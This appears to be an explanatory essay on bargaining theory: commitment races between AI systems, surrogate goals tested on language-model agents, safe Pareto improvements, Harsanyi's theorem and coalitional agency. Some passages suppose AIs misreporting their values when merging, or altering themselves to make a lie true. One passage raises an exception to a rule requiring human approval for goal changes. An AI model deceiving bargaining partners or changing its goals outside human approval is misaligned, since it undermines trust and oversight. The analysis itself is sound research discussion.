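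The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but this would have broken too many conventions to be politically workable. Fearon therefore suspects that when leaders cannot divide a prize, the obstacle is usually domestic politics rather than the prize itself. A lottery over the prize also runs into the commitment problem. If A and B draw lots and B loses, B gets nothing by accepting the result but can still expect 0.3 from a fight.

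Some choices within one life are indivisible. Suppose Maria is torn over whether to have a third child. She cannot compromise on the decision itself, but she can link it to others, for example by having the child and moving closer to her parents. A coin toss would help less, because she can ignore the result if she dislikes it. Inner conflict also differs from war because it need not produce a winner. If Maria hesitates for long enough, she will have no third child, however strongly she wanted one.

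A lecture outline, *The Causes of War*, adds the costs of peace to Fearon's list. Suppose A and B could keep their agreement only by staying heavily armed, at a cost of 0.15 each. Peace would then leave them 0.7 to share, less than the 0.8 they can together expect from war.

### Commitment races

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause fights. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AI systems that want the same resource. Each can build a successor that will demand 60 percent of it whatever happens. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in their demands before they discover that the demands are incompatible.

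Suppose the two divide the resource equally if neither commits, a flexible party gives way to a committed one, and a fight leaves each with 0.2. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B commits to demanding 0.6 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to demanding 0.6** | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| **A stays flexible** | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, A's best move depends on B's. If B is flexible, A gains 0.1 by committing. If B has already committed, A loses 0.2 by doing the same. Committing is therefore better for A on average as long as A thinks the chance that B has committed is below one third. If each side puts that chance at a quarter, both commit and both end up with 0.2. Each side also has a reason to act quickly,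 because if it stops to investigate, the other may commit first.

The AIs might avoid conflict by adding an escape clause to their commitments, so that each demands 60 percent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni notes that an AI might keep its commitment unconditional because it fears that others would exploit the clause by making high demands.

Another proposal is never to give in to threats, which would make threatening pointless. In an online discussion of the agenda published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, one participant objected that this ignores the order of events. A threatener who knows about the policy has no reason to commit to carrying out a threat, but one who expected a different policy may already have committed, in which case the threat remains in place.

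A person can make incompatible commitments too. On Monday Maria promises a client a drawing by Friday night, and on Tuesday she promises her children Friday night at the fair. But when she makes the second promise, she can remember the first. A race like the two AIs' can happen only if neither party can see in time what the other has done, which is less likely when they share a memory.

### Surrogate goals

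If the parties cannot rule out conflict, they may still be able to make it less harmful. One proposed way is to use a surrogate goal, an extra goal that someone gives to a representative so that threats will be aimed at it instead of at something the person really cares about. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on the risks of extreme suffering, described the idea in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore instructs his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely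 to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

The trust and the cooperative could use the same device. Instead of threatening to close the track, the trust would threaten to burn money, and would lose as much by doing so as by closing the track. The cooperative's representative would treat the burning as if it were as bad for the cooperative as the closure, so the land would be divided as it would be under the original threat. But if the talks failed, the cooperative would be left with 5 instead of 2.

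For this to work, Alice must believe that Bob's agent will respond in the same way to both threats. She also needs a reason to switch to the new threat, since the two are equally useful to her. Bob could make his agent slightly more responsive to the new threat or slightly less responsive to the old one. The second change is risky because if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal and threatens the advertisements anyway, Bob's agent will resist more than he would have wanted.

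Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can respond to both threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse. The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
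- Further training taught a model to answer threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary threats.
- A three-step program asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response in a fresh conversation.
- A variant of that program used a model trained specially for the rewriting.

The fresh conversation matters because the model that decides never learns that the real threat was harmless. Further training matched the original responses best, the three-step program came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, the three-step program changed behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and further training changed it by about 9. The larger change is a worse side effect because Bob doesn't want his agent to protect money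 from burning for its own sake.

The experiment shows that fairly simple methods can produce the required responses, at least in older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It included no opponent, so it did not test whether a real threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch to threatening it. It is also unclear how to design a surrogate goal when the target can do more than give in or refuse. For example, if Bob could answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, someone would have to decide which response to burned money corresponds to that.

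### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. Another kind is simulated conflict, in which the parties negotiate as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

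Agreeing to replace a real war with a simulated one can help even when both sides are too optimistic to accept an ordinary deal. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts A's chance at 0.3, no division of the prize satisfies both. But a simulated war would avoid the losses of a real one, so A would expect 0.6 from it instead of 0.5, and B would expect 0.7 instead of 0.6. Both would gain, although their estimates cannot both be right. They would still have to agree that the simulation was fair, and a fair simulation may require information that each has reason to hide.

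Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, replace conflict with a game played on paper. If the commitment race were played this way, each party would write "commit" or "stay flexible", and the result would determine what each receives. If both wrote "commit", they would keep the resource intact instead of fighting over it, but give 0.6 of its value to an outsider. Each would be left with 0.2, the same as after a fight, so the incentives would not change.

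The parties gain because the outsider pays for this chance in advance, as a bet that may lose. An outsider who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that both will write "commit" should be willing to pay up to 0.06. At that price, each party is better off by 0.03 whatever happens. The parties must not make other commitments before the sale, the outsider must have no influence on how they play, and the price must stay hidden until afterwards so that the parties can't infer from it what the outsider expects.

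The scheme also assumes that the parties would play the paper game as they would have played the real one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes that two games with the same structure lead to corresponding outcomes once plainly inferior moves are removed from both. This is plausible for a program whose choices depend only on the payoffs, but less certain for people, who may write "commit" more freely when they know nobody will fight.

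Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested other versions on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 moves. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. But payments tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to adopt.

### Why parties might refuse

A party may still refuse a safe Pareto improvement, because making conflict less harmful can encourage higher demands, as insurance can encourage careless driving. Suppose that in the commitment race, an arrangement gave each party 0.4 instead of 0.2 when their demands clashed. Committing would then never be worse than staying flexible and would sometimes be better, so both would commit and each would get 0.4. Without the arrangement, committing and staying flexible are equally good for each party when the other commits with probability one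 third. If both committed at that rate, each would expect about 0.47. The arrangement would therefore make both parties worse off, because the harm from more frequent clashes would outweigh the benefit of milder ones.

DiGiovanni therefore expects parties to join only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more. The agenda considers two ways to make this condition precise. Under participation independence, a party makes the same demand as it would if the other side had not joined. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. An AI that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known beforehand that the other side would stay out, satisfies the first condition and violates the second. Researchers have not settled which condition parties would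 insist on.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study parties that have definite beliefs about each other and act through programs that can respond to one another. According to the agenda, they found conditions under which every party prefers to take part, and no party ends up worse off than if it had fully given in to the others. In the commitment race this would guarantee each side at least 0.4. The result depends on several assumptions that the agenda hopes to relax:

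- The parties choose their commitments independently of each other, so none can influence the rest by moving first.
- No party expects those who stay out to bargain harder against those who take part.
- Each party can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, as well as what it actually does.

The parties may also prefer different safe improvements, and then they face a new bargaining problem. According to a 2026 summary by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a party's willingness to take part may also signal how aggressive it is. There is little evidence for any of this. The field has about two and a half full-time researchers, according to a recruitment notice from the center, and a reader of the agenda asked for a list of concrete situations in which the idea would help.

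DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but worries that an early decision could prevent it. For example, developers might sensibly guard against bad goals by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. Even without the approval rule, surrogate goals may work only if the parties adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

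## Merging several value systems into one

Two parties with separate goals will keep finding things to dispute. They could avoid this by merging into one agent with one utility function. The trust and the cooperative, for example, could dissolve and give the wood and the meadow to a new foundation, which would have no partner to threaten or cheat. But they would first have to agree on the foundation's goals.

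### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi found that a few mild-looking assumptions almost settle the matter. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. A group of two must maximise

*w*ₐ × *u*ₐ + *w*ᵦ × *u*ᵦ,

where *u* is a member's utility and *w* is a fixed weight. The theorem assumes the following:

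- Each member ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
- The group also ranks them by expected utility.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
- If every member finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also finds it better, the group prefers it.

Harsanyi wanted to give utilitarian ethics a firmer basis, and he later called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial", as Mongin (1994) records.

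*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. Applied to the land, the proof compares two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | The trust gets the wood and the cooperative gets the meadow | Neither gets anything |
| Second toss | The trust gets the wood and the cooperative gets nothing | The cooperative gets the meadow and the trust gets nothing |

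Both tosses give the trust an even chance of the wood and the cooperative an even chance of the meadow. Neither founder cares which toss takes place, so the foundation must be indifferent too. Since it ranks prospects by expected utility, its scores for the two outcomes in the first row must have the same average as its scores for the two in the second row. If it scores "neither gets anything" as 0, its score for satisfying both founders equals its score for satisfying only the trust plus its score for satisfying only the cooperative. When only the trust's share is at stake, the foundation must rank prospects as the trust does. Its score is then the trust's utility multiplied by a constant, which is the trust's weight.

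An egalitarian could object that the second toss always leaves one founder with nothing, while the first treats them alike. The proof excludes that concern because neither founder has it. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that people who value equality can ask for equal prospects before the coin lands, which both tosses provide, or for equal results afterwards, and that these two standards often conflict.

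The theorem does not determine the weights. If the group only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, which is the condition Harsanyi used in 1955, a member's weight can even be zero or negative, and the group would work against a member with a negative weight. *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* explains how the stronger condition in the list above makes every weight positive, though a weight can still be very small.

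Another of Harsanyi's arguments does supply weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the society and therefore gives everyone's utility equal weight. Mongin and Pivato discuss the objection that someone who sets aside all her own preferences may no longer be a definite person who could judge anything. The argument helps even less in a merger, because the trust and the cooperative each know which party they are. They have to bargain over the weights, and their fallback points and threats will affect the result.

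Even then, weights are a clumsy way to record a bargain, because a range of weights can produce the same outcome. Suppose the trust's weight is *w* and the cooperative's is 1 − *w*. The trust values the wood at 8 and the cooperative values it at 4, so the foundation gives it to the trust whenever *w* is above one third. It gives the meadow to the cooperative whenever *w* is below three quarters. Every weight between one third and three quarters therefore gives the trust 8 and the cooperative 6.

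Nash's rule gave a different deal, in which the cooperative kept a sixteenth of the wood and the payoffs were 7.5 and 6.25. The foundation could choose that deal only if the weight were exactly one third, but it would then be equally happy with any division of the wood and might give all of it to the cooperative. So no choice of weights makes the foundation prefer the deal its founders may have agreed on.

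### Alice, Bob and the cake

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who studies agents made of subagents, uses a similar example to argue against merging. Alice and Bob want to merge, and each values cake in proportion to the amount they get, without limit. The merged agent would score the options for distributing ten cakes as follows.

| Alice's weight | All ten to Alice | Five each | All ten to Bob |
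|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values either gives one of them all the cakes or doesn't care how the cakes are divided. If it doesn't care, the smallest outside incentive could lead it to move all the cakes from one to the other. Ngo objects more broadly that once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing protects their separate interests. They might want the new agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their values can't include that.

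Several readers replied that Ngo had not taken the assumption of proportional value seriously. If ten cakes really are ten times as good as one, Alice will gladly give up a guaranteed share of cakes for an even chance of slightly more than twice as many. A merger with equal weights can offer both of them such a chance. Suppose they have $100 to spend on cake, and that next year a cake will cost $1 to deliver to one of them and $1.25 to the other, with each equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. If each spends $50, each gets either 50 or 40 cakes, which averages 45. The merged agent would spend the whole $100 on whoever is cheaper to supply. Each would then get either 100 cakes or none, which averages 50, so both should agree to merge.

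Few people have such preferences, and for everyone else the problem may disappear. If Alice and Bob each value every doubling of their own cakes equally, an agent that gives Alice a weight of 0.6 and Bob 0.4 will give her six cakes and him four. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests another solution in a similar example with tokens instead of cake. Bob could take all the tokens and compensate Alice in cash.

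Another reader argued more generally for merging. Ideal bargainers would reach the Pareto frontier, and when lotteries are available, every point on it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The weights determine a single deal where the frontier is curved, but where it is straight, as with the cakes, many deals tie and a coin toss can decide which agent to build. The reader expected realistic preferences to usually produce a curved frontier.

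Ngo accepted these points about ideal bargainers but thought the approach breaks down as soon as the bargaining is slightly less than ideal. One problem is lying, because the merged agent needs to know how much Alice and Bob value things and may have no source except what they say. If the foundation's founders had agreed on equal weights, the cooperative could have claimed to value the wood at 9 instead of 4, and the foundation would have given it the wood as well as the meadow.

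A reader suggested that AIs could prevent such lies by building the merged agent together. Each would watch the construction, check the program, and then shut down and hand over its resources. Ngo replied that this works only if the program contains a readable utility function, which a neural network may not. Even then, an AI that had falsely claimed that going without cake made it furious might find it worthwhile to change itself to make the claim true. Others proposed judging an AI by its past behaviour, or having both sides reveal their inner workings at the same time. These remedies could work if detecting deception is easier than deceiving, but Ngo saw no general reason to expect that between equally intelligent agents.

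*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for many people. It raises the related danger that people might destroy or modify others to make the combined utility function more favourable to themselves.

The other problem is reneging. The loser of a coin toss for all the cakes would be tempted to break the deal, as would a state that lost a prize by drawing lots. Ngo compares this with a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, and it would be more efficient for one to decide everything while giving due weight to the other's interests. Few people would agree to this, because the spouse in charge would have little reason to keep considering the other's interests. Ngo thinks countries put up with the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

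He also suggested that parties merge more easily when their goals are simple and visible. Companies can combine because both aim to make money for shareholders. Royal marriages could unite kingdoms because the rulers' interests stood in for their countries' much messier ones. One reader feared that this would pressure people and AIs to adopt simple goals before they understood what they wanted. Ngo answered that few agents want their goals simplified, so they have a reason to cooperate in resisting that pressure.

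The replies successfully defend the theorem, because Ngo's cake example shows only that the weights leave some choices open, and ideal bargainers can settle those in other ways. But his answer is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Two parties would end up with a weighted sum if they could read each other's goals and bind themselves permanently, which parties in conflict usually cannot do.

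### Fair lotteries and the independence axiom

Suppose Alice and Bob both want a cake that can't be cut. Many people would say they should toss a coin for it. But an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities can never prefer the toss to both alternatives, giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all three options.

The assumption responsible is the independence axiom, one of the four axioms on which expected utility theory rests. It concerns three prospects, A, B and C. If an agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer

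a chance *p* of A and otherwise C

to

a chance *p* of B and otherwise C.

The independence axiom requires that an agent's ranking of A and B within a lottery not depend on what would have happened on the other branch. If the agent finds A and B equally good, swapping one for the other inside a lottery must leave the lottery equally good. If a group is indifferent between Alice getting the cake and Bob getting it, a fair toss between them must therefore be as good as a toss that gives Bob the cake either way. A group that prefers the fair toss violates the axiom. The economist Peter Diamond rejected independence in 1967, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list rejecting it as one of the main ways to resist Harsanyi's theorem.

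The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom too. In the series that begins with Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, he proposes that agents multiply utilities where Harsanyi would add them. For two members, the agent maximises

E[*u*ₐ]^*p* × E[*u*ᵦ]^(1 − *p*),

where E means the expected value and *p* is the first member's share of influence. This is the weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution with both fallbacks set to zero. If getting the cake is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, then giving it to either person yields a product of 1 × 0 = 0. The toss gives each an expected 0.5, so the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the agent prefers it. (With equal influence, the exponents only take the square root, which doesn't change the order.) The agent has to average over the coin first and multiply afterwards. If it multiplied first, it would get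 0 for heads and 0 for tails, and the toss would lose its advantage.

As with Nash's rule, changing the unit of one person's utility does not change which option has the largest product, though it can change which has the largest sum. But the option with the largest product, unlike the one with the largest sum, depends on where each person's zero is set. Garrabrant thinks a reasonable zero, such as a default outcome, is easier to find than a common unit for different people.

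Garrabrant presents maximising the product of utilities as a point of agreement between two moral views. A utilitarian maximises the total, and so may have to devote everything to Cookie Monster, who gets enormous utility from each cookie. An egalitarian helps whoever is worst off, which may mean devoting everything to Oscar the Grouch because hardly anything pleases him. Both problems depend on how the theorist scales the utilities. Garrabrant argues that there is always a scale on which the two views recommend the same choice, and that this choice has the largest product.

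In the land example, Nash's deal gained the trust 2.5 and the cooperative 1.25. If each party's gain from this deal counts as one unit for that party, a sixteenth of the wood is worth 0.2 units to either. Every division of the wood near that deal then has a total gain of 2, so a utilitarian ranks them all equally. Nash's is the only one of them that gives each party a gain of 1, so an egalitarian prefers it.

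In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant uses a story about a married couple, again called Alice and Bob, to defend breaking the axiom. (VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory.) Alice would like to live in Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, where he would much rather live than in either city. The numbers below are invented to fit the story.

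| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 19.7 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 17.6 |

If California were not a possibility, both rules would send the couple to Boston. When California is possible, the sum still favours Boston as the second choice, but the product favours Atlanta. Bob is already likely to get what he wants, so it seems fair that Alice should get her way if the offer doesn't come. The product therefore violates independence, because the chance of California changes how the couple ranks the other two cities.

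The standard defence of the axiom is that anyone who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose the offer falls through. The couple had planned to move to Atlanta, but now that California is no longer possible, they prefer Boston. Someone could charge them a penny to change the plan, and they would have paid for a result they could have chosen for free at the start. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* develops a defence of this general kind, based on what happens to an agent that makes several choices in a row.

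Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse to pay. They still consider Atlanta fair because the plan they chose gave Bob a good chance of getting California. Like the agents that Thornley defended, they compare whole plans, so they do not lose the penny.

This answer works for the couple as a unit, but it depends on Bob keeping his promise. One reader objected that Bob still wants to live in Boston, and that his promise has only made going there less attractive. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser in the same situation needs no promise, because it still wants to follow the plan it made beforehand. The reader added that Bob could compensate Alice for agreeing to Boston, which might leave both better off than they would be in Atlanta. Garrabrant replied that he had chosen such a large decision because adequate compensation might be impossible.

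Another reader proposed keeping the axiom and describing the outcomes more fully. "Atlanta after a lost chance of California" could count as a different outcome from "Atlanta when California was never possible", and the couple could assign them different utilities. This removes the contradiction, but if every preference for fairness becomes part of the outcome, the axiom no longer excludes anything the couple might do.

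People also violate independence for reasons other than fairness. Many would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10 percent chance of $5 million over an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice removes an 89 percent chance of $1 million from both options in the first, so independence forbids this combination. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such violations as regular and predictable in experiments. They cast doubt on expected utility as a description of how people choose, but they don't support fair lotteries between several people, because they concern one person's attitude to certainty.

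For parties that merge, the dispute may matter less than it seems. A reader of Garrabrant's essay recalled an old example about two AIs, one of which wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and the other at least 60 percent turned into staples. An agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly easier to achieve. If the paperclip AI knew in advance that this would be staples, it would refuse to merge. Another reader pointed out that the AIs could toss a coin first and then build an agent with only the winner's goal. The coin toss happens once, before the merger, and both AIs and the agent they build obey the axiom throughout.

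A one-time lottery settles only the decisions the founders foresee. In the couple's case, maximising the weighted sum means choosing Atlanta over Boston if Alice's weight is above 0.6 and Boston if it is below, whether or not California is possible. Choosing by the product amounts to giving Alice a weight above 0.6 when Bob may get California and below 0.6 when he can't. Unlike a merged agent with fixed weights, one that follows the product can make this adjustment when new options appear. Garrabrant's proposal is therefore most attractive when the parties don't know what decisions they will face, but in that situation it also requires them to keep to plans that one of them may regret.

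### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato consider this a serious limit because the theorem does not extend well to cases where people assign different probabilities. In those cases, a group that respects its members' unanimous wishes may be unable to rank prospects by any single set of probabilities.

Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows why with another cake example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both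 prefer this second policy.

A robot with fixed weights would never follow that policy. If both weights are above one third, it halves the cake whatever the colour. If either Alice's or Bob's weight is above two thirds, it always gives that person the whole cake. Giving the robot its own opinion about the colour doesn't change this. With equal weights, half a cake each scores 40 in total and a whole cake for one person scores 30, so the robot would reject a bet that both its owners want.

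Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had already worked out what an efficient joint agent must do instead. When it judges how well an action serves Alice, it must use Alice's beliefs, and when it judges how well the action serves Bob, it must use Bob's. It must also shift weight towards whoever better predicted what it has observed. After an observation *o*, the new weight of party A is

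*w*ₐ × P*ₐ*(*o*) / [*w*ₐ × P*ₐ*(*o*) + *w*ᵦ × P*ᵦ*(*o*)],

where P*ₐ*(*o*) is the probability that A had given to the observation. Suppose that A and B start with weights of 0.5 and that an event happens to which A gave a probability of 0.9 and B gave 0.3. A's term is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total, 0.6, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the event had not happened, the terms would have been 0.05 and 0.35, and the weights would have become 0.125 and 0.875.

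The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence, but here it revises how much each party's interests count. In the cake case, if the cake is red, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and she gets all of it. If she and Bob had each been only 60 percent sure of their colour, her weight would have risen to 0.6 and the robot would have halved the cake. Both would have preferred this too, since the bet would then have been worth only 18 to each. When the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's.

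Both parties sign because each trusts its own forecast. A thinks there is a 90 percent chance of getting a weight of 0.75 and a 10 percent chance of getting 0.125, which averages about 0.69. B thinks there is a 70 percent chance of getting 0.875 and a 30 percent chance of getting 0.25, which also averages about 0.69. The two forecasts can't both be right, but neither party would want to sign a contract without the bet.

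Such a merger is less clearly good by any standard other than the parties' own. Alice and Bob accept the bet only because they disagree about the cake, and at least one of them is badly mistaken. Someone advising them both might want them to compare their evidence first. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have already done this, that each knows what the other believes, and that neither wants to change their mind any further.

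The assumption is hard to meet. Critch points out that if Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she might do better to trade part of her weight for his information. He also notes that parties could misreport their beliefs as well as their values. An efficient merger can still be unfair, so the parties have to agree on starting weights that leave each better off than it would be under its fallback.

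Critch also applies the result to a single mind. Suppose a person is torn between several outlooks, each combining beliefs about the world with values. If she handles them efficiently, evidence for an outlook's beliefs will also increase the influence of its values. Maria's ambition might come with the belief that a partnership would bring her more freedom, and her care for her children with the belief that it would bring more late nights. If the late nights come, her children will count for more in her decisions. Critch suggests that such a change could feel like finding the answer to a moral question. He gives no evidence that minds work this way, though it is an appealing description of how some people change their minds.

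The shifts also accumulate. If a second event follows to which A again gave a probability of 0.9 and B gave 0.3, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. After a third such event, B has less than 4 percent. A party that gave zero probability to something that then happens loses all its weight for good because of its forecast, even if nobody has found fault with its values.

B will therefore want to leave long before that. After the first event, its weight is 0.25. If it still believes its own forecasts, it expects the next bet to raise its weight to about 0.52, but it would expect 0.69 if it could start again with equal weights. Signing gave it a chance of winning the first bet, and that chance has gone. The robot's owners are in the same position once they have seen the cake. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing under the contract, but he would get 20 if they reopened the contract and cut the cake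 in half.

Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. If the parties dissolve when they merge, as the two landowners would, nobody is left to back out. But Critch and Russell expect that people and states will usually continue to exist alongside the agent they build, and may keep some control over it. Bob, for example, could switch off the robot before it hands Alice the cake.

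## Coalitions that keep their members distinct

If Alice and Bob can still switch off their robot, they remain separate parties who have agreed on a way to act together. Ngo calls this coalitional agency and thinks it is the usual condition of intelligent agents at every scale, from the drives within a person to companies and countries. A coalitional agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate under rules that none of them gains by breaking, and each subagent may consist of smaller ones.

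Ngo described the idea in his essay *Coalitional agency* (2024) and proposed more specific rules in March 2025. He credits Minsky with the picture of a mind as a society and wants to add a mathematical account of how its members reach decisions, which he has only sketched so far.

### Bargaining over procedures

Suppose the trust and the cooperative expect to inherit more land but don't know which plots or when. Agreeing on a method for deciding who gets what would be much easier than agreeing in advance on every possible case. If just twenty yes-or-no facts mattered, such as whether a plot has water or a road, a contract covering every case would need over a million clauses. Ngo compares four forms that a joint agent could take.

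| Form | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | A contract assigns every plot the parties can foresee | It can reach the Pareto frontier | It gives no answer in unforeseen cases |
| Single utility function | A foundation maximises a weighted sum of both parties' utilities | It obeys the axioms of expected utility | It is inflexible, and the parties have no reliable way to learn each other's utilities |
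| Decision procedure | Each party states how much it wants a plot, and the higher claim wins | It handles new cases, and the parties can actually carry it out | It rewards exaggeration, and its results are hard to predict |
| Incentive-compatible procedure | When two plots arrive, a coin toss decides who picks first | It handles new cases and gives nobody a reason to lie | It is hard to design, and its results are hard to predict |

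A procedure's results are hard to predict because it has no goals of its own and only turns its members' choices into a decision. By contrast, anyone who knows a utility maximiser's goals and beliefs can work out what it will do.

The parties can still compare procedures without knowing which plots will arrive. Suppose they inherit two plots a year, each party values one plot at 3 and the other at 1, and they share a favourite half the time. If a coin toss decides the owner of each plot separately, each party expects an average value of 2 a year. If a coin toss decides only who picks first, each party gets 3 when their favourites differ and has an even chance of 3 or 1 when they share one. That averages 2.5 a year, so both should prefer picking in turn.

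Ngo suggests using a bargaining solution such as Nash's to choose the procedure, though he knows of little work on the question. The example is easy because the parties are in identical positions. If they could also use a biased coin that let the trust pick first 80 percent of the time, the trust would expect 2.8 and the cooperative 2.2. They would again have to bargain over how to divide a gain in order to choose between the two coins.

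### I cut, you choose

Ngo's main example of an incentive-compatible procedure is the rule for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose half of the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice values the chocolate half at 8 and the vanilla half at 2, while Bob values each at 5.

If Alice cuts and doesn't know what Bob likes, she can protect herself by making two pieces worth 5 each to her. One contains five eighths of the chocolate, and the other contains everything else. Bob values them at about 3.1 and 6.9, so he takes the second. He would only hurt himself by pretending to prefer the first. If Alice had made one piece worth more to her than the other, Bob might have taken it.

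But if Alice knows Bob's tastes, she can do better by separating the chocolate from the vanilla and leaving a few crumbs of chocolate on the vanilla piece. Bob takes that piece, which is worth slightly more than 5 to him, and Alice gets almost 8. The rule gives Bob a reason to choose honestly, but it gives Alice a reason to cut evenly only if she can't predict his choice. Bob is still sure of at least half the cake by his own standards. Subagents that share a memory would often know each other's tastes, so whichever one cut the cake would have an advantage.

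Ngo also lists simpler procedures. The subagents could each control one type of decision, take control at random, vote between two options, or let one of them choose which other will decide. For example, Maria's ambition might control her afternoons, and her care for her children might control her evenings. Neither would have to report anything, so neither could gain by lying. But this kind of rule can also prevent trades that would help both subagents. If her ambition badly needed one particular evening, it could not give up an afternoon to get it.

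### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's more ambitious proposal builds on active inference, a theory from neuroscience which holds that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register. If a prediction turns out wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it true. In this theory, goals are predictions so rigid that acting is easier than revising them. A thirsty person, for instance, predicts that she will drink, and she reaches for a glass to make the prediction true.

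Ngo treats a subagent as a fairly consistent cluster of such beliefs and goals. When subagents disagree, the standard model averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. A subagent can then gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo would replace the average with three mechanisms.

He would use a prediction market to combine beliefs. Subagents would trade shares that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so the price of a share would be the agent's estimate of the event's probability. If the price is 0.6 and one subagent believes the probability is 0.4, it expects to gain 0.2 on every share it sells at that price. If it keeps selling until the price falls to 0.3, it expects to lose 0.1 on each share sold there, so it would expect to lose money by misleading the rest of the agent. Traders also have a reason to remove contradictions. If shares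 in "rain" and "no rain" both cost 0.6, a trader can sell one of each for 1.2, pay out 1 either way, and keep 0.2.

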